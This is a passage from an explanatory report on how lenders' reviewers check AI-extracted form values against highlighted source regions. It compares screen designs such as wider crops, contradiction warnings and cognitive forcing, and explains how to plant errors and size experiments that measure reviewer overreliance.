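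Suppose a more careful reviewer loses two hours for each missed error. Without a link, every step is worth doing. Looking through the other pages takes 60 seconds and saves 72 on average, so this reviewer catches all 20 errors. Now suppose there is a link, and seeing the value match its box makes the reviewer feel that a problem elsewhere is half as likely. Looking through the other pages now seems to save only 36 seconds, so the reviewer stops doing it and misses 10 errors. The match doesn't justify that confidence, because the old salary would match the payslip either way. The same link has increased this reviewer's overreliance, as the pessimistic account predicts.

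If this is right, both accounts describe real effects, and which is stronger depends on the lender's errors and on what its reviewers did before they had links. Links should help a lender with many misread scans and hurried reviewers, but could hurt one with accurate software, complicated files and reviewers who used to read them.

This reconciliation is an inference that no study cited here has tested directly. None varied the effort of checking the match while holding the effort of checking the meaning constant, or measured whether a match makes reviewers less worried about the rest of the file. The experiments in the table also differ in other ways that could explain their results. For example, the maze participants had practised with feedback, and Si and colleagues' explanations came with a verdict that the paragraphs lacked. The sorting also leaves out the basketball experiment, where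 the links exposed the planted errors but people caught no more of them.

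## Which screen designs could make reviewers check the value and not just the box, and how can they be tested?

A reviewer who has matched 4,250.00 to its box still has to find out whether the borrower earns that much. A lender could redesign the screen to show more evidence of the borrower's income, or to hide the value or the highlight until the reviewer has looked for the answer. Most of these designs have not been tested on forms, and the best experiment on withholding information used photos of meals.

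### A wider crop

The simplest change is to show the whole line, with its label and column heading, instead of a few digits. This targets selection errors, such as entering net pay as gross pay, where the crop would show "Net pay 3,187.50". Including the top of the payslip would also show the employee's name and the pay period, which would help with joint applications and four-weekly pay.

The main drawback of a wide crop is the space it takes up. The digits have to be smaller to fit, so a misread digit is harder to see, although the screen could show an enlarged number above the full line. In a long table, the column heading may be far from the number or on an earlier page, so the software would have to find it and display it beside the value.

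None of the studies covered here compared narrow and wide crops. In the basketball experiment, a description beside each linked number served as a label but didn't help people catch more errors. Labels may matter more to a reviewer who would otherwise see only digits. But a visible label isn't always enough, since clinicians accepted "persistence" for a persistent cough even though the word "cough" was visible. A screen could instead ask the reviewer to confirm the label, for example with "Is 'Net pay' the right line for this field?", but this is also untested.

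### Other places with the same value or label

The screen could list other places in the file that might hold the answer. How much this helps depends on what the software searches for:

| Search | What it finds besides the highlighted gross pay |
|---|---|
| The value, 4,250.00 | The opening balance on page 2 |
| The exact label, "gross pay" | Gross pay for the year to date on page 1 |
| Any wording for a salary | The year-to-date figure, and the new salary of 3,400.00 on page 3 |

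A search for the value helps when the software took the right number from the wrong place. A search for the label could reveal something the software skipped, such as a second payslip. Only a search by meaning finds the letter, which exposes the context error.

The list should put different amounts first, because other copies of 4,250.00 do little to help the reviewer judge whether the income is right. An entry such as "3,400.00, employer's letter, page 3" is more useful than ten repeats of the old salary. The list adds reading time, because dates and round amounts can occur dozens of times in a 600-page file. This design is also untested. It resembles Fok and Weld's proposal to draw the routes to all the exits of a maze instead of one, but they only predicted its effect.

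### Passages that conflict with the value

The software could look for passages that contradict the value and warn the reviewer, instead of listing every candidate. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for summaries of many documents. It splits each sentence of the summary into single claims and searches the documents for relevant sentences. A language model then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. The screen shows the label beside the claim and uses different colours for supporting and contradicting passages.

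In one example, a summary described Hurricane Harvey as a Category 5 storm when it reached land. The system marked that claim as contradicted and highlighted two sentences that gave Category 4. It marked another claim in the same summary sentence, that the storm grew over warm water, as supported. A link to a single source could easily have led the reader only to the supporting document.

The search keeps a sentence if its meaning is close enough to the claim's, or if the two share enough words:

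word overlap = words that the claim and the sentence share ÷ words in the claim

Suppose the claim is "The gross monthly pay is 4,250.00", which has six words, counting the number as one. If the employer's letter says "Your gross monthly pay is now 3,400.00", it shares four of those words (67%). The payslip line "Gross pay 4,250.00" shares three (50%). A search by word overlap can therefore find the letter, which a search for the exact number would miss.

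Xu and colleagues tested the system with 18 people, but every version of the screen had the same labels and coloured passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warnings work. Only the arrangement of the 60 documents changed. People scored an average of 6.33 on ten tasks when the documents were in a list, and 8.61 when the software arranged them on a canvas, either by their relation to the summary or by their similarity to each other. Scores improved most clearly on questions about topics and relevant documents. The arrangement had no significant overall effect on how well people picked out the contradicted or unsupported claim.

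The PaperTrail experiment comes closer to testing warnings. Its marks lowered people's trust in the model but did not lead to significantly more edits.

Warnings can also do harm if reviewers assume that any value without one is correct. Suppose 10 of 1,000 values are context errors and reviewers catch 4 of them by reading the files. If they instead relied entirely on a tool that flags 7 of the errors, they would catch 7, but with a tool that flags only 3, they would catch fewer than before. A lender should therefore measure what the tool misses before relying on it. If the tool also flagged 5% of the other 990 values, reviewers would have to check about 50 false warnings. An old payslip could easily cause one, because it correctly shows a different salary.

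### No highlight when the match is weak

To address invented values and misleading boxes, the software could also show no highlight when it finds only a weak match. This is probably worthwhile, given how much misleading highlights harmed accuracy in the experiments by Ramírez and colleagues, but they didn't test a screen that withheld only weakly matched highlights.

The screen should still show the value, with a note that the software found no source. The reviewer then has to search for it by hand. If 50 of 1,000 values lost their highlight and each took 20 seconds to find, the extra work would take about 17 minutes.

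A match can also be weak because the value occurs more than once, as 4,250.00 does on two pages. The software could then highlight both places or neither. But a cut-off based on match strength would still leave the old salary highlighted, because it matches the payslip perfectly. Reviewers might even trust the remaining highlights more once they know that the software hides weak ones.

### Marking the place before the value appears

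The screen could hide the extracted value and its box until the reviewer has clicked where they think the gross monthly income is. It would then show the software's value and region, and the reviewer would look again if the region differed from the place they clicked. This targets selection errors and wrong regions. The click is independent evidence because the reviewer chose the place without knowing the value, unlike a box found by searching for the value.

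This design catches a context error only if the reviewer reads far enough. A reviewer who stops at the payslip will click on the old salary, and their agreement with the software will look like strong confirmation.

This design makes reviewers do the searching that the link was supposed to spare them. At 20 seconds per field, it would add almost 14 hours to a file with 2,500 fields, but only about three minutes if the lender used it for the ten most important ones. Nobody has tested it on forms. In the trial of Data Abstraction Assistant, independent extraction was slightly more accurate than checking with links, but much slower. Clicking on a few places is much less work than filling in a second form, but it may also improve accuracy less.

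### Deciding before the highlight appears

A less demanding version shows the value but hides the highlight until the reviewer has accepted or queried the value, so the reviewer must judge it without the reassurance of a matching box. The main evidence for this approach comes from research on "cognitive forcing", which means interrupting people's quick judgements so that they think about a decision.

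Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed photos of meals to 199 online workers. For each meal, people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a suitable replacement, each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. Two ordinary designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. The three forcing designs worked as follows:

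- People made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The table shows which ingredient people chose to replace when the AI was wrong.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
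| Another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |

The three forcing designs clearly reduced overreliance, though people still did much worse than those without AI. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than a simple delay. When Buçinca and colleagues also counted the choice of replacement, the fall in overreliance was smaller, from 30% to 26%, and could have been due to chance.

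Over all the meals, people chose the right ingredient about equally often with the ordinary designs (56%) and the forcing designs (57%). Since the forcing designs helped when the AI was wrong, they must have lowered accuracy when it was right, and the averages imply a drop from roughly 72% to 67%. If the same changes applied to 1,000 extracted values with 20 errors, reviewers would correct about 4 more errors and reject about 50 more correct values. That could be worthwhile for a borrower's income, but probably not for a middle initial.

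People also found the forcing designs more complex, and the designs helped some people more than others. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, the share of fully correct answers when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could have been due to chance.

The meal results may not carry over to forms. In the forcing designs, people could think about the meal before they saw the AI's answer, whereas a reviewer who can't see the highlight still sees 4,250.00 in the field. Hiding only the highlight is therefore untested, and it may do less than hiding the value as well. Reviewers would also spend more time searching the document. Even a 30-second wait per value would add more than eight hours to checking 1,000 values. Many review screens already show the highlight only after a click on the field, but this differs from the button design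 because reviewers click to open the field, before they have thought about the value.

### What the rules ask for

European law addresses overreliance directly but does not prescribe a screen design. The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, *Article 14*, published online by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to stay aware of automation bias and to override the output. The rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. According to the National Law Review, this year's amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 for uses including credit assessment. Whether Article 14 applies to document extraction depends on how the lender uses the software. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission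 guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), turning unstructured data into structured data can be exempt as a "narrow procedural task". The exemption fails if the software profiles people or belongs to a larger system that materially influences a decision about a person, so extraction that feeds an automated credit score could well count as high-risk. A journal article, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argues that the Act focuses on providers and does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance in April. It is not enforceable, is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI, although banks should still decide on suitable controls for tools outside its scope. A framework for examiners from the OCC (2026),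 another US bank regulator, explains how to evaluate advanced AI in areas such as credit decisions and covers human-in-the-loop controls and testing.

### Planting errors to test a screen

A lender can test its own screen by putting known errors into copies of closed files and counting how many its reviewers catch. Experienced staff first need to agree on the correct value of every field, because the files may also contain real errors. The planted errors should cover each kind that matters to the lender:

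| Error | How to plant it | Where the box goes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Change one digit of a correct value | Around the right number |
| Selection | Enter the net pay as gross pay | Around the net pay |
| Context | Enter the old salary in a file with a letter about a pay cut | Around the old salary |
| Omission | Leave out the income from a second payslip | No box for that income |
| Invented value | Enter a number that isn't in the file | Wherever the lender's software would put it, if anywhere |

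In a test of selection errors, the box has to be on the wrong value too. If a tester types the net pay into the field but leaves the box on the gross pay, the two obviously don't match, and the highlight will look more useful than it is.

The lender then assigns reviewers at random to a screen with highlights or one without. Both groups get the same files, extracted values and confidence scores. The lender can test a wider crop or a warning in the same way, but should change one feature at a time. Xu and colleagues kept the warnings constant, which let them measure the effect of layout precisely but not the effect of the warnings.

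For each planted error, the lender should record whether the reviewer accepted the value, changed it to another wrong value or corrected it, much as Buçinca and colleagues did with the meals. The lender also needs to count the correct values that reviewers query and time each file as a whole. It should also log which pages reviewers open, because this may explain any difference in missed letters.

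Reviewers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which files are in one. They shouldn't hear which errors they missed until the test is over, because that feedback could change how they check the remaining files.

The lender should report the results separately for each kind of error. Suppose a test contains 50 misread digits and 50 context errors, and highlights cut the accepted misreadings from 20 to 5 but raise the accepted context errors from 25 to 35. The total falls from 45 to 40, so the highlights appear to help, but reviewers have accepted ten more outdated salaries. A different mix of planted errors could reverse the overall result.

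### How many errors and reviewers a test needs

The size of the test depends on the size of the difference the lender wants to detect. The students who judged highlighted answers accepted about 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% without highlights. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, using the usual 5% significance level, the formula is

errors per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

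where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of errors that reviewers accept on the two screens. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The students' unrounded rates, 45.17% and 27.79%, give 117 planted errors per group. (The rounded rates give 122.) A difference about half as large, such as a fall from 45% to 37%, needs 589.

If 2% of values are wrong, as they might be in ordinary work, each group has to check 5,850 values to see 117 errors. Planting errors in 10% of the values would cut that to 1,170. But reviewers who keep finding errors are likely to look harder than usual, so the smaller test would probably make both screens seem safer than they are.

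The formula also assumes that each judgement is independent. In practice, a careful reviewer catches many of the errors and a hurried one misses many, so ten judgements by one person tell the lender less than ten judgements by ten people. To allow for this, the lender multiplies the number of errors by

1 + (errors per reviewer − 1) × ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one reviewer's judgements are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than judgements by different people, and 1 if each reviewer catches everything or nothing. The lender would have to estimate ρ from a small trial run. If it were 0.1, the test would need these numbers:

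| Planted errors per reviewer | Errors per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 164 | 33 |
| 10 | 223 | 23 |
| 20 | 340 | 17 |
| 50 | 691 | 14 |

At a 2% error rate, a reviewer has to check 500 values to encounter ten errors. That takes less than an hour and a half at 10 seconds per value, but more than 12 hours at 90 seconds, which is closer to the time needed if the reviewer also looks through the other pages. Giving each reviewer more errors reduces the number of reviewers needed, but with ρ at 0.1, each group still needs at least 12, however many values they check.

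A lender with a smaller team could have every reviewer use both screens, in random order and with different files on each. This compares each reviewer with themselves, so differences between careful and hurried reviewers matter much less. But habits can carry over. A reviewer who has just spent a morning following boxes may read the first few files without boxes differently from one who never had them.

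These numbers are for one kind of error, so a lender would need four times as many planted errors to measure misread digits, selection errors, context errors and omissions separately. If that is too many, it could start with context errors, where a highlight is most likely to do harm. It should also decide beforehand how large an increase in missed errors it would tolerate, because in a small test, reviewers with highlights could miss ten more context errors in every hundred without the difference being statistically significant.
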